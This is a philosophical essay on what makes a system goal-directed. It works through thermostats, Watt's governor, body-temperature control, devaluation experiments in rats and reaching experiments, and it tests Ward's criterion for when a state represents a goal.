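A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it returns there if someone flicks it. A pendulum with some friction also returns to rest after a gust of wind sets it swinging. Both are plastic and persistent with respect to their resting states, but almost nobody thinks that either has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel saw that it was serious, because if every return to equilibrium counted, nearly all processes would be goal-directed and the term would be useless for telling them apart.

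A pendulum can't be ruled out as goal-directed just because a steady push keeps it displaced. A pendulum one metre long, in a wind that pushes the bob with a tenth of its weight, hangs about 10 centimetres off centre for as long as the wind lasts, whereas Powers's subjects brought the cursor back while the disturbance was still acting. But a proportional thermostat also leaves its room a little too cold for as long as the cold weather lasts.

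The marble does worse on Powers's test, though the result depends on what the observer counts as a correction. An observer who ignores the slope of the bowl will expect a flicked marble to roll away, and will count its return as a correction. An observer who includes the slope, as ordinary physics does, will predict the return and see no correction. The last step of the test gives a clearer answer. Covering the cursor removed the subject's view of it without changing the handle or the disturbance. The marble has no sensor to cover, and one cannot stop its return without changing the forces on it. However, this step involves more than watching the system's behaviour from outside.

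### Nagel's independence requirement

Nagel tried to exclude the marble and the pendulum with a third condition, adapted from Sommerhoff. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A pendulum fails this condition because gravity fixes the force pulling the bob back for any given displacement. Nagel contrasted this with the governor on a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, its arms can hang at any angle whatever the engine's speed, so the arrangement of the parts, rather than a law of nature, ties the angle to the speed.

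Bedau finds it hard to say exactly which variables must be independent for the contrast to hold. If any two will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, because the length of the band varies with the temperature and gravity does not. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude Nagel's own example of the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood's water content and coordinate with each other no more than gravity does with the magnet.

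The independence condition might instead apply to the disturbing force and the restoring force. This also excludes too much, because the restoring force matches the disturbance in any goal-directed system that is working properly. Nagel replied that the two forces must be independent apart from the match the system itself produces, as the engine's governor does. Bedau answers that if the bowl is smashed, nothing returns the marble to the bottom, so the match between push and return depended on how the bowl was built, just as it depends on the linkage in the engine.

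Making a mechanism more complex does not give it a goal either. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet. A waterfall powers the magnet, and traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of the band. The pendulum still has no goal, even though the path from disturbance to restoring force is now long and indirect.

Bedau concludes that the missing ingredient is value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, whereas a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anything. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it balance, the marble's behaviour would be part of something goal-directed. This explains fairly well why people talk about the organ and the bare bowl differently, but it is less convincing as an account of guidance, because Bedau accepts that the marble moves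 in the same way in both cases. Benefit also seems unnecessary, since a thermostat in an abandoned house still switches on the boiler when the room cools, even though this does nobody any good. None of the conditions Bedau rejects requires an internal state that specifies the goal, which is what the four-part model adds.

### Implicit goal-directedness

Some philosophers think a more modest version of the behavioural approach is defensible. They distinguish explicit goal-directedness, which involves a representation of the goal state, from implicit goal-directedness, which depends only on causes and dynamics. On their view, behaviour is implicitly directed at an outcome if it converges coherently on it across different circumstances, whether or not anything inside the system represents that outcome. They accept that the older causal accounts failed, and propose a new causal condition to replace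 Nagel's.

Their case rests largely on how scientists work. A biologist can establish what an animal's movements converge on before anyone knows the mechanism behind them or how the behaviour evolved. Since each of these can be known without the others, what the movements converge on seems to be a separate kind of fact. It can also differ from the behaviour's evolutionary function, as it does with the plankton that follow the light.

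The jumping spider *Portia* shows why it is useful to have a notion of goal-directedness that doesn't involve representation. Okasha describes how *Portia* takes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey on the way, and how it appears to scan the ground before setting out. Although this looks like planning, experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. The hunt is plastic and persistent, so it is correct to describe it as directed at the prey, but the detours don't prove that the spider has a route in mind. For the four-part model, then, implicit goal-directedness supplies a candidate goal but leaves open whether that goal is represented.

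### Field theory

A rival view places the source of direction outside the system. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) accept persistence and plasticity as hallmarks of goal-directed systems, though not as a definition. They argue that systems achieve both because a larger structure, which they call a field, surrounds and guides them. A homing torpedo, for example, moves within the sound coming from its target ship. If a current drags the torpedo off course, the sound still guides it back, and the torpedo can reach the ship from any starting point within range. Similarly, a chemical gradient spreading from food guides a bacterium, and sunlight guides the turning of a young sunflower.

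Babcock and McShea accept that the torpedo needs its electronics and the sunflower its genes, but argue that these parts carry no information about which way to go. Sunflowers have an internal daily rhythm, but in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp they stop turning from east to west. *Agency as Internal Control* adds the case of dung beetles, which roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles cannot steal it. The beetles steer by polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted them with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

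The theory also answers the old worry that goal-directed behaviour requires future causes. According to a summary from Duke University, the apparent magic of goal-directed systems involves space rather than time. The field is large enough to direct the system almost wherever it wanders, so no future cause is needed. But this notion of direction is very broad. Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree, since gravity directs it to the bottom, and it seems they would have to accept the same of the marble.

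The examples show that directed systems depend on outside information, which any feedback account already accepts. They are weaker evidence that the goal is outside. If two thermostats hang side by side in air at 20 °C, one set to 18 °C and the other to 22 °C, only the second will turn on the heating. The surrounding air can't explain the difference. Similarly, a torpedo with its steering reversed would use the sound of the ship to steer away from it. Babcock and McShea themselves say that knowing the field is not enough to tell whether something in it will behave in a goal-directed way, because that depends on its internal mechanisms.

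When the direction seems to come from within, they reply that "external" means outside the guided part, which may lie deep inside an organism. They suggest that when a swimmer leaves the shore to get away from noisy children, a large pattern of brain activity, corresponding to the desire for quiet, surrounds and directs a smaller centre that controls movement. This fits a thermostat poorly, since the dial doesn't surround the strip that it adjusts. They could say that the direction comes from the person who turned the dial, much as they hold that a hammer has a function only within the field of someone's intentions. But the thermostat goes on holding 20 °C after that person has left the house. Some philosophers of biology also criticise field theory. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) groups it with other views that explain the ends of living things without appeal to norms, and challenges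 it in favour of a different account of living systems.

### Several goals for one record

Even careful experiments can be consistent with more than one candidate goal. A thermostat that reads three degrees low responds to any disturbance in the room the same way as an accurate one set three degrees higher. Their dials specify different temperatures, so someone has to look at the dial and check the sensor to tell them apart.

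Identifying a system's goal from its behaviour is harder when the system never reaches that goal. Tugby takes an example from Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole but nothing comes out. The cat's behaviour so far fits the goal of catching a bird as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse. Tugby finds that the most obvious ways of identifying the goal by what the cat would do if a mouse appeared either face counterexamples or become vacuous. A cat waiting for a mouse might also chase a bird that landed beside it, and it might run from the mousehole if a dog came in at the same moment as the mouse. One can add that the cat would pursue the mouse as long as nothing turned it from its goal, but this assumes the goal that the behaviour was supposed to identify.

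Okasha concludes from such cases that it would be better to abandon a purely behavioural definition and appeal to something inside the system. A salmon may be heading for the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up, so we can't identify its goal by seeing where it arrives. People's goals are even harder to identify this way, because people often drop or replace a goal after one failure.

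Powers's test can sometimes detect control even when the system fails to reach its goal, because it measures opposition to a disturbance. It would detect the effect of a heater that is too weak for a very cold night, since the heater still slows the room's cooling. But if someone has cut off the gas, the test detects no opposition. The room cools exactly as it would without a thermostat, even though the dial is still set to 20 °C and the strip still closes the contact.

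## Deciding whether the goal is represented inside the system

The four-part model requires a represented goal mainly because of cases in which the goal never comes about and behaviour alone does not reveal what it was. Suppose the gas is off in two cold houses, and the thermostat is set to 18 °C in one and 22 °C in the other. Both thermostats call for heat, neither boiler fires, and the houses cool in the same way. An observer could tell from the dials, but not from the temperature record, that the two systems have different goals.

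### Missing and impossible goals

The missing-goal objection is almost as old as the feedback theory of purpose. In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time" if a system is to attain it. By 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor had raised the problem of goals that do not exist, and Israel Scheffler later developed it. Tugby gives the example of scientists who search for a chemical element with no hope of finding it. If there is no such element, it can't send them signals, and no alternative routes lead to it, so the search can't be plastic in Nagel's sense. But they are still searching for that element, not another.

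A thermostat can have an impossible goal too. On a 5 °C day, the heater in the earlier example can't warm its room above 35 °C. If someone turns the dial to 40 °C, the heater stays on all day, exactly as it would with the dial at 38 °C.

Defenders of a purely behavioural account can appeal to what the system would do in other circumstances, but it is hard to do this without assuming the goal in advance, as Tugby found with Scheffler's cat at the mousehole. Scheffler's example of a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door raises a further problem. Even if one could say exactly when the dog would leave, something has to make it true that it would. The natural candidate is the dog's goal, in which case the goal explains the hypothetical behaviour and not the other way round.

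An internal representation avoids these difficulties because it can specify something that doesn't exist, as an architect's drawing can show a house that nobody builds. Fred Adams held in 1979 that a feedback system works from a representation of its target, so the target does not have to send any signals. On his view, the position of a thermostat's dial can be that representation.

Critics replied that this requires too much of a thermostat. The capacity to be about something that does not exist is a standard mark of intentionality, and many philosophers think only minds have intentionality. Andrew Woodfield held that talk of representation in such machines is at best a metaphor taken from the mind. A possible answer, based on George Molnar's work, is that purely physical properties can also point to things that never happen. Sugar, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water.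 Tugby thinks this theory has serious problems. Whether Woodfield was right depends on what a state has to do to count as a representation, and we can't determine that from intuitions about thermostats.

### The Job Description Challenge

In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey argued that people tend to confuse the question of what makes a physical state function as a representation at all with the question of what makes it represent one thing and not another. He called answering the first question the Job Description Challenge. Meeting it requires describing, in causal or computational terms, what the state does in the system, and showing that its being about something matters to how the system uses it. With a thermostat, it is easy to explain why the setting would represent 20 °C and not 25 °C, but much harder to explain why it represents anything.

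Ramsey mainly worried that scientists use the word "representation" too freely. They often say that a brain state represents something because it reliably responds to that thing. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but few people would say it represents them. Ramsey called such states receptors and compared them to relay switches. A good job description for representations has to exclude receptors without excluding everything, and it should fit ordinary examples such as maps and books. Some philosophers think he dismissed receptors too quickly, or doubt that a scientific concept has to answer to the everyday one.

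Nearly all of these examples concern states that carry information about the world, whereas a goal is a state that shapes what a system does. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls the second kind directive states and asks what makes one of them a representation. Everyday directive representations include blueprints and the footprints painted on the floor of an airport body scanner. Ward calls the directive counterpart of Ramsey's receptor a trigger, a state that reliably causes a specific behaviour and does nothing more. The heart's contractions move oxygen-carrying blood around the body without representing an instruction to deliver oxygen. Similarly, the firing of a nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but we need not suppose that the firing represents a command.

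Existing answers to Ramsey's challenge don't carry over well to goals. Some philosophers think that a state represents a thing by tracking it, but a system can't track a warm room that doesn't exist yet. Others require that the state can occur when the thing is absent, as when someone imagines a bagel. This condition suits perception, because a state that occurred only when a bagel was present could never misrepresent one as present, but it doesn't help distinguish goals from triggers.

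### Ward's criterion

Ward starts from what people gain by calling a state a representation. In perception, it helps them explain how something stays constant while other things vary. For example, an animal can recognise an object from near and far although the image on its eye changes. With directive states, the outcome stays constant while the behaviour needed to produce it varies. A cook who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have. A state of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in planning movement, can lead a monkey to grasp objects of different shapes with different combinations of fingers. Mentioning the outcome these varied behaviours are for helps explain why they all end in the same way. If a state always produced the same behaviour, a plain causal explanation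 would be enough.

Under Ward's criterion, a directive state is a representation if and only if its causal contribution to some outcome is "specific" and the state is "decouplable" from any one behaviour. A decouplable state could help produce the same outcome by other means.

A state is "specific" to an outcome if, roughly, small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they contribute in the same way to many other actions. The outcome can be as narrow as closing the hand on a cup or as broad as buying a train ticket. A state is "decouplable" if it could produce the outcome by different means, even if it never does. For example, a brain state that always produces a grasp by the same finger movements still qualifies if it would produce the grasp with other fingers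 when one was injured.

On one reading of Carolyn Price's rival account, a state represents a goal only if the behaviour it produces serves different functions on different occasions. Raising an arm, for example, can be a greeting or a way to keep the sun out of one's eyes. Ward objects that a bacterium's whip-like tail also serves different functions, since it moves the bacterium sometimes towards food and sometimes away from danger. That alone can't show that the bacterium represents anything, because the mechanism behind the movements might be extremely simple. Price's condition also excludes an animal's navigation system if its only function is to bring the animal back to its birthplace. Ward thinks such a system could well represent the birthplace as a goal, for instance if one state made the animal swim when in water and fly when in the air.

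### Objections to the criterion

The most serious objection is that anyone can make a state look flexible by dividing behaviour finely enough. The heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, so perhaps it has two ways of moving blood. Ward offers two replies. The context of the explanation might decide which differences count, but then a state could be a representation for one scientist and not for another. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. This reply needs an account of what treating them differently involves, which Ward admits may be circular. The problem remains open, though accounts of perception that rely on decoupling face it too, since an object seen from a millimetre further away could count as a new stimulus.

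Another objection comes from the study of signals. Following David Lewis, some philosophers hold that a signal is a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and a statement if the response depends on the circumstances, which seems to be the reverse of Ward's criterion. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signal represents something and ask only what kind of content it has. If a fixed response were enough to make a signal a representation, each heartbeat would be a command to the blood. The two views may also be closer than they seem, because a command can always lead to the same outcome, such as everyone leaving a building, even when people take different routes.

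Ward's criterion would also disqualify many of the "motor commands" that neuroscientists describe. She accepts this and thinks scientists should attribute such content more sparingly.

### A thermostat with one device and a thermostat with three

Ward does not discuss thermostats, so the verdicts here apply her criterion but are not hers. The first case is a thermostat that can only switch a furnace. Its setting makes a specific causal contribution, because turning the dial up by one degree raises the temperature range the room stays within by one degree. But the setting can affect the room only by closing a contact that fires the furnace, and if the furnace breaks down, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room.

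The furnace-only thermostat fails if we treat it as Ward treats the heart. The furnace runs for half the time on a mild day and most of the time on a cold one, but this is like the heart beating faster. A better argument for the thermostat is that the same setting fires the furnace at 17 °C and leaves it off at 23 °C, and both responses help bring the room to 20 °C. However, the heart also alternates between contracting and relaxing, and Ward counts this as a single way of moving blood.

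Now suppose a single setting of 20 °C controls a furnace, an air conditioner and motorised vents. When the room is at 17 °C and it is freezing outside, the furnace comes on. When the room is at 23 °C, the controller opens the vents if it is 12 °C outside and starts the air conditioner if it is 30 °C. If the furnace breaks down and it is 25 °C outside, the controller can warm a cold room by opening the vents. The setting contributes to one outcome through several behaviours, so it meets the criterion.

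Three separate thermostats, each set to 20 °C and connected to one device, could produce much the same behaviour as one thermostat connected to all three, but each setting could only switch its own device. To find out which arrangement a house has, one can turn a single dial and see whether all the devices change the temperature at which they respond.

Treating representation as a job means that the same dial could represent 20 °C in one house and nothing in another, since whether a part does a job depends on what it is connected to. It also means that the standard example of the four-part model fails a strict reading of the model's first part. The best response is to distinguish two standards. A furnace-only thermostat has a state that specifies a goal, because the setting fixes the temperature at which the heating would stop. That is enough to tell apart the two houses without gas, and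 it is all that the first part of the model needs. Ward's criterion sets a higher standard, which matters when someone wants to explain flexible behaviour by what the system represents.

### Content from design and content from an observer

Ward's criterion depends only on what a state can cause, but many philosophers think that its history matters too. Their view, teleosemantics, is that a state gets its content from what evolution selected it to do or, in a machine, from what a designer made it to do. This view is attractive because it allows for error. Suppose a thermostat's dial has slipped, so that the furnace cuts out at 23 °C when the pointer is at 20 °C. If we consider only present causes, the system's goal is 23 °C and it achieves it. But the thermostat was designed so that this setting means 20 °C, so on the teleosemantic view it is faulty, as the occupant would also say.

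Goals depend on an outside standard, such as the designer's intention, more than readings do. A sensor's reading is false if the room is at some other temperature. But if a thermostat is set to 31 °C, then 31 °C is its goal, even if everyone in the house would prefer 21 °C. The setting can be wrong only relative to some further standard.

But a designer's intention does not determine the temperature a thermostat maintains. In the house with the slipped dial, the best prediction for tomorrow's temperature is 23 °C. A thermostat whose parts had come together by accident would also control a room's temperature just as well as a designed one. Defenders of teleosemantics can say that the accidental thermostat controls the temperature without representing it, but then whether it has representations makes no difference to what it does.

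Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, agree that meaning depends on norms that make error possible, but they base those norms on how a living thing maintains itself rather than on its evolutionary past. A thermostat would still lack such norms, because it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Ward requires only that the state contribute causally to the outcome, but her account can also take a teleosemantic form, which would require the state to have the function of bringing the outcome about.

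A more sceptical view is that the setting means 20 °C only because people find it useful to describe it that way. The best-known source of this idea is Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them reliably predicts what it does. He was willing to include thermostats. Ramsey's challenge still arises on this view, as Ward notes, but the challenge is then to say which properties make a state worth describing as a representation.

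Proportional control gives the sceptic a good argument. The controller in the earlier example ran its heater at 0.5 × (20 − T) of full power, where T is the room temperature, and on a 5 °C day the room settled at 19.06 °C. But the same rule can be written in another way:

0.5 × (20 − T) = 0.47 + 0.5 × (19.06 − T).

The left side describes a controller that aims at 20 °C and always falls a little short. The right side describes one that aims at 19.06 °C, normally runs at 47 per cent of full power, and hits its target exactly on a 5 °C day. The two sides are equal at every temperature, so no experiment on the room could distinguish them. The choice between them is up to the observer unless the device has a separate part that holds one of the two numbers.

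The argument doesn't extend to every controller. With integral control, the room can settle only at the temperature where the error is zero, so there is just one candidate. The two houses without gas also differ regardless of how anyone describes them, because if the gas came back on, one boiler would stop at about 18 °C and the other at about 22 °C.

### Watt's governor

The best-known dispute about representation in a control device concerns the governor on Watt's steam engine, whose weighted, spinning arms swing outward as the engine speeds up and so close the steam valve. In 1995 Tim van Gelder used it to argue that good control does not need representation. An engineer could design a governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and then adjusts the valve. In Watt's governor, the speed continuously affects the angle of the arms, and the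 angle continuously affects the speed through the valve, without any such sequence of steps. Van Gelder's test for representation was whether describing a part as a representation explains anything that could not be explained otherwise. He thought that the equations of motion already explain the governor completely.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does stand in for the speed. The valve can't respond to the speed directly, so Watt needed a part that carries information about the speed in a form that can move the valve. In 2000, Anthony Chemero accepted that one can describe the arms as representing the speed, but doubted that the description adds anything to the equations.

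This dispute is about the feedback, specifically whether the governor represents the engine's current speed. Ward concludes that the angle of the arms isn't a directive representation of the valve opening, because the arms can open or close the valve in only one way, by moving the parts that connect them to it.

Neither debate locates the governor's goal, which would have to be a desired speed. In an idealised governor with light arms, the balls hang a distance

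h = g/ω²

below the pivot, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the rate of rotation in radians per second. If the governor turns 60 times a minute, h is about 25 cm. At 66 turns a minute it is about 20.5 cm. The linkage determines how far the valve is open at each height, so a mechanic who adjusts its length changes the speed at which the engine settles. The length of the linkage is therefore the closest thing the governor has to a dial.

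It is a poor dial, however, because each load has its own steady speed and nothing in the mechanism marks one of them as the right one. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must be further open, which requires the balls to hang lower and the engine to run more slowly. If a certain load needs the opening that corresponds to 27.5 cm, the governor will settle at about 57 turns a minute. The governor is a proportional controller without a separate set point, so its exact goal is partly a matter of description, as with the two ways of writing the heater's rule. It also fails Ward's criterion, since the linkage works only through the valve. Watt's governor is therefore a weak example of a represented goal, although it is an excellent example of feedback and correction.

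### Body temperature

The human body keeps its core close to 37 °C by shivering, sweating and changing the flow of blood to the skin. The traditional explanation treats the brain as a thermostat. In this account, a centre in the hypothalamus combines temperature signals from all over the body, compares the result with a set point, and turns the responses on or off.

The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky rejected this picture in a 2007 review. He argued that each response has its own loop, with its own sensors and nerve pathways, and starts at a particular combination of core and skin temperatures, so no part of the brain has to work out an overall body temperature or compare it with 37 °C. The loops stay coordinated because they all act on the same body, so when shivering warms it, the sensors in the other loops register the change. Romanovsky preferred the term "balance point" for the temperature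 at which the effects of the loops and the surroundings balance.

For example, a body that started to sweat above 37.2 °C and to shiver below 36.6 °C would stay between those limits in most weather. (The figures are illustrative, and the example ignores the skin.) An observer would reasonably guess that it was aiming at about 37 °C. Yet it would contain two thresholds, neither of them at 37 °C, and no state that specified a temperature between them. This case is like the house with three separate thermostats.

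A person with a rising fever shivers at a temperature that would normally cause sweating. This could happen because the brain has raised a single set point, or because one chemical signal has shifted several separate thresholds together. Cases in which the thresholds move in opposite directions are more informative. Under general anaesthesia, the temperature at which people begin to shiver falls by several degrees, while the temperature at which they begin to sweat rises slightly. Moving a single set point can't explain both changes, although someone who believes in a set point could say that anaesthesia makes the responses less sensitive to it.

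If Romanovsky is right, the body's automatic control of temperature has feedback and correction but no represented goal of 37 °C. Each loop has a threshold, but the loop controls only one kind of response, so the threshold looks like a trigger by Ward's criterion. A cold person's desire to get warm, by contrast, is a clear case of a directive representation, because it can lead to different deliberate actions, such as putting on a coat, lighting a fire or going indoors. But the goal is to feel warm, and few people have a core temperature in mind when they reach for a coat.

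### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists can't observe an animal's goal directly, but they can test whether the animal acts on a representation of what its behaviour will bring. They train it to work for a food, make the food unattractive, and then see whether the animal still works for it.

The psychologist Christopher Adams (not Fred Adams) and Dickinson (1981) reported two experiments of this kind in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and received another type regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the second. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by following the food with an injection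 of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill, as *Place vs. Response Learning* explains.

Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

The rats received no food during the test, so they could not learn from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Both groups had been ill after eating, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. *A theory of actions and habits* (2019) sets out the reasoning behind the experiment: if rats press the lever because they know that pressing causes pellets, then making the pellets undesirable should reduce the pressing.

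Long training can change the result. In 1982 Christopher Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. The aversion to the food reduced pressing after the shorter training but had no clear effect after the longer training. Psychologists call pressing that persists in this way a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever prompts it whether or not the animal still wants the food.

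Sensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of practice. Rats that practised a sequence of actions for 60 days were as sensitive, on an overall measure, as rats that practised for 20 days. Having a choice during training also seems to matter. In one experiment, young children performed actions to see video clips. Those who could choose between two actions during training later avoided the one that led to a devalued clip. Those who had trained on one action at a time later chose the two equally often, although both groups had performed the actions the same number of times in training.

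A rat that keeps pressing may not have acquired the aversion, so experimenters need to check. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats whose pressing did not fall after devaluation but who went to the food tray less often than rats without the aversion (F(1, 28) = 10.576, p < 0.01), which shows that the aversion had worked. Because the food's value affected one behaviour but not the other in the same test, it would be misleading to classify the whole animal as either goal-directed or habitual. When the lever began to deliver the food again, rats that had received only a salt solution before training sessions pressed less, showing that experiencing the bad outcome could correct the habit even though the earlier aversion had not.

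Outcome devaluation keeps the behaviour the same and changes the value of its outcome, whereas Ward's criterion is whether the behaviour could change while the outcome stays the same. An experiment with a cross-shaped maze is closer to Ward's criterion. If a rat has learned to find food by turning right, the experimenter can start it from the opposite arm. A rat heading for the place will now turn left, while a rat that has learned only a response will turn right again and miss the food. A rat that turns left could still fail a devaluation test, for instance if it went to the same place whether or not it wanted the food.

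A thermostat can't take a devaluation test, because it stores no information about what its heating leads to and a warm room can't be made less valuable to it. Its setting may still specify a goal. Similarly, a rat that presses a lever out of habit may have a goal that is nearer than the food. Its movements still adjust to get the lever down if it approaches from a new angle, or uses its left paw because its right one is sore. Devaluing the food shows that the food doesn't guide those movements, but leaves open whether the rat represents the lowered lever as a goal.

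## Checking the feedback and the correction it produces

A dial set to 20 °C specifies a temperature even if the thermostat is in a drawer. The setting can guide something only if the other three parts of the model are also present, and an observer can check for them with four questions.

1. Does the signal report the condition that the goal concerns? A car's speedometer usually measures how fast the wheels turn. On ice the wheels can spin while the car barely moves, and the cruise control then holds the speed of the wheels instead of the speed of the car.
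2. Does the signal arrive in time to alter the output? A cook who tastes the soup on the stove can still add water. A cook who reads about the salt in next week's restaurant review can do nothing for that soup.
3. Does the output depend on the error? The direct way to find out is to change the reading and nothing else. Merely watching may not settle it, because a system that is already on course has nothing to correct, like Harry Frankfurt's driver who coasts downhill ready to brake.
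4. Does the gap shrink over repeated corrections?

Some arithmetic helps with the last question. Suppose a hand is 8 cm to the left of a target, and each correction moves it by r times the remaining gap. After n corrections the gap is

8 × (1 − r)ⁿ cm,

where a negative number means that the hand is now on the right. If r is 0.5, the gap goes 8, 4, 2, 1. If r is 1.5, the hand overshoots every time but still closes in: 8, −4, 2, −1. If r is 2.5, the gap grows: 8, −12, 18, −27. The corrections work as long as r is between 0 and 2.

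Late information narrows that range. If each correction responds to the gap from one step earlier, r has to be below 1. Correcting by 1.5 times the gap, which worked with fresh information, now produces gaps of 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29. A signal can therefore arrive soon enough to change the output but too late for corrections of that strength to close the gap.

### Feedback within an act and between attempts

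A darts player sees where each dart lands and adjusts the next throw, but cannot correct a dart already in the air. There is a feedback loop across the series of throws, but not within the flight of a single dart. Before applying the four checks, one therefore has to specify which process is being checked.

Correction and learning are harder to separate in reaching movements, because people correct a reach while making it and also learn from one reach to the next. In *Adaptive reliance on the most stable sensory predictions enhances perceptual feature extraction*, participants saw a display rotated by 10° and changed the direction of their hand movements over a few trials. To confirm that they had learned, the experimenters had them point at targets without visual feedback. Any change in direction that remained could not be a response to what they saw during that movement.

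Experimenters can also isolate this learning with a false error that participants cannot correct. In *Signatures of contextual interference in implicit sensorimotor adaptation*, the cursor moved outward as the hand did, but always at a fixed angle of 30°, 45° or 60° from the target, whichever way the hand went. The experimenters told participants to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. Earlier work had shown that people adapt to such a cursor without intending to. The hand's direction has no effect on the cursor's direction, so the cursor is not status feedback in the sense of the four-part model, but the false error still alters later attempts.

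Another way to separate the two is to remove a distortion halfway through a movement, as *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* did in a tracking task. Participants could not tell a 20° rotation from no rotation. Their paths changed in response to it, but the change did not last once the rotation stopped. A 60° rotation, which they noticed, still affected their movements after it stopped. The response to the smaller rotation therefore looks like correction from current feedback. The larger rotation changed something more lasting, perhaps a deliberate strategy.

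### Moving the target during a reach

When people point at something that appears to one side, their eyes jump to it first. This jump, a saccade, starts about 200 milliseconds after the target appears, and the hand starts moving 50 to 100 milliseconds later. Saccades usually stop about 10 per cent short of the target, and a second, smaller saccade brings the eyes onto it. People are poor at noticing small displacements of the target while their eyes are moving.

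Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc used this in a 1986 experiment. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. On some trials, in random order, the target jumped slightly nearer or farther during the saccade. Participants lost sight of their hand as soon as it moved. None of them could report a jump, yet their hand landed nearer or farther by the same distance the target had moved. These reaches took about as long as ordinary ones, and the hand's speed rose and fell in one smooth curve. Deliberate corrections usually add a second small movement and make the reach take longer.

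Participants could not see their hand, so they could not have corrected it by seeing that it was about to miss. The experimenters hypothesized that the eyes locate the target more precisely at the end of the saccade, and that the brain compares this new location with its information about the unseen limb. Gaveau and colleagues add that experimenters must keep such jumps rare and unpredictable, since people would otherwise adapt to them.

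One could describe the jump as a change of goal, like someone turning the dial while the boiler is running. If the goal is instead to touch the target wherever it is, the jump is like someone opening a window. On both descriptions, the error changes mid-movement and the output follows it, as the second and third checks require.

The timing of the correction is further evidence that it comes from feedback. Desmurget, Turner and colleagues, in *Updating Target Location at the End of an Orienting Saccade*, found that people reached more accurately when the target stayed visible than when it vanished as the eyes began to move. The hand's paths in the two conditions separated only after the hand had reached its peak acceleration, whereas a better initial plan should have changed the path from the start.

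People can begin to correct for a target's jump before they become aware of it. In a 1991 experiment, Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod asked participants to shout when they noticed that the target had moved. The hand began to correct more than 300 milliseconds before the shout, though some of that interval is presumably the time it takes to shout. A stricter method is to test separately whether people can detect the jumps. *Automatic Online Motor Control Is Intact in Parkinson's Disease* used jumps of 3.5 cm, which the experimenters expected to go unnoticed, and 7 cm, which they expected people to notice. Participants then judged in a forced choice whether a target had moved.

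Fast correction does not respond to every kind of error. In 2000, Pisella and colleagues asked people to stop their hand if the target moved. For about 200 milliseconds, they could not help correcting towards the new position. In a second experiment, people pointed at a green target beside a red one, and the two sometimes swapped colours as the hand set off. Participants told to stop now made no automatic corrections, and those told to correct took significantly longer to complete the movement. The goal was defined by colour, but the fast process seems to have used only position, so its signal failed the first check.

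A slower process could still use the colour. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) argue in *Intentions* that a single action can involve three levels of control. At the top level, a person keeps the action in line with their reasons for it. At the middle level, they fit it to the situation they perceive. At the lowest level, motor control works automatically on a very fine timescale. Each level has its own goal and information, so the four checks can give different results at each one.

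### Falsifying the feedback

In the target-jump experiments, participants couldn't see their hand. *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998) describes an experiment that instead gave participants false visual feedback on some trials. Participants used a stylus to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet, while a mirror hid the hand and reflected a line from a computer screen. On normal trials this was the line they were drawing, and on the others the computer rotated it to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees.

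Participants consistently moved the hand the opposite way, so that the line they saw ran straight. For a 10° turn and a line 20 cm long, the hand would end about 3.5 cm to one side. When the experimenters asked which way the hand had gone, participants grossly underestimated the deviation. Nine got its direction wrong, and four got it right. In a second session they answered by drawing a line with their eyes closed, and did no better. Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate.

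The line misrepresented where the hand was, but it accurately showed what mattered for the task, which was whether the line looked straight. The hand's path was only the means, and it had to vary to keep the line straight, much as the handle's movements varied in Powers's tracking experiments. This makes it less surprising that people corrected well and knew little about how they had done it.

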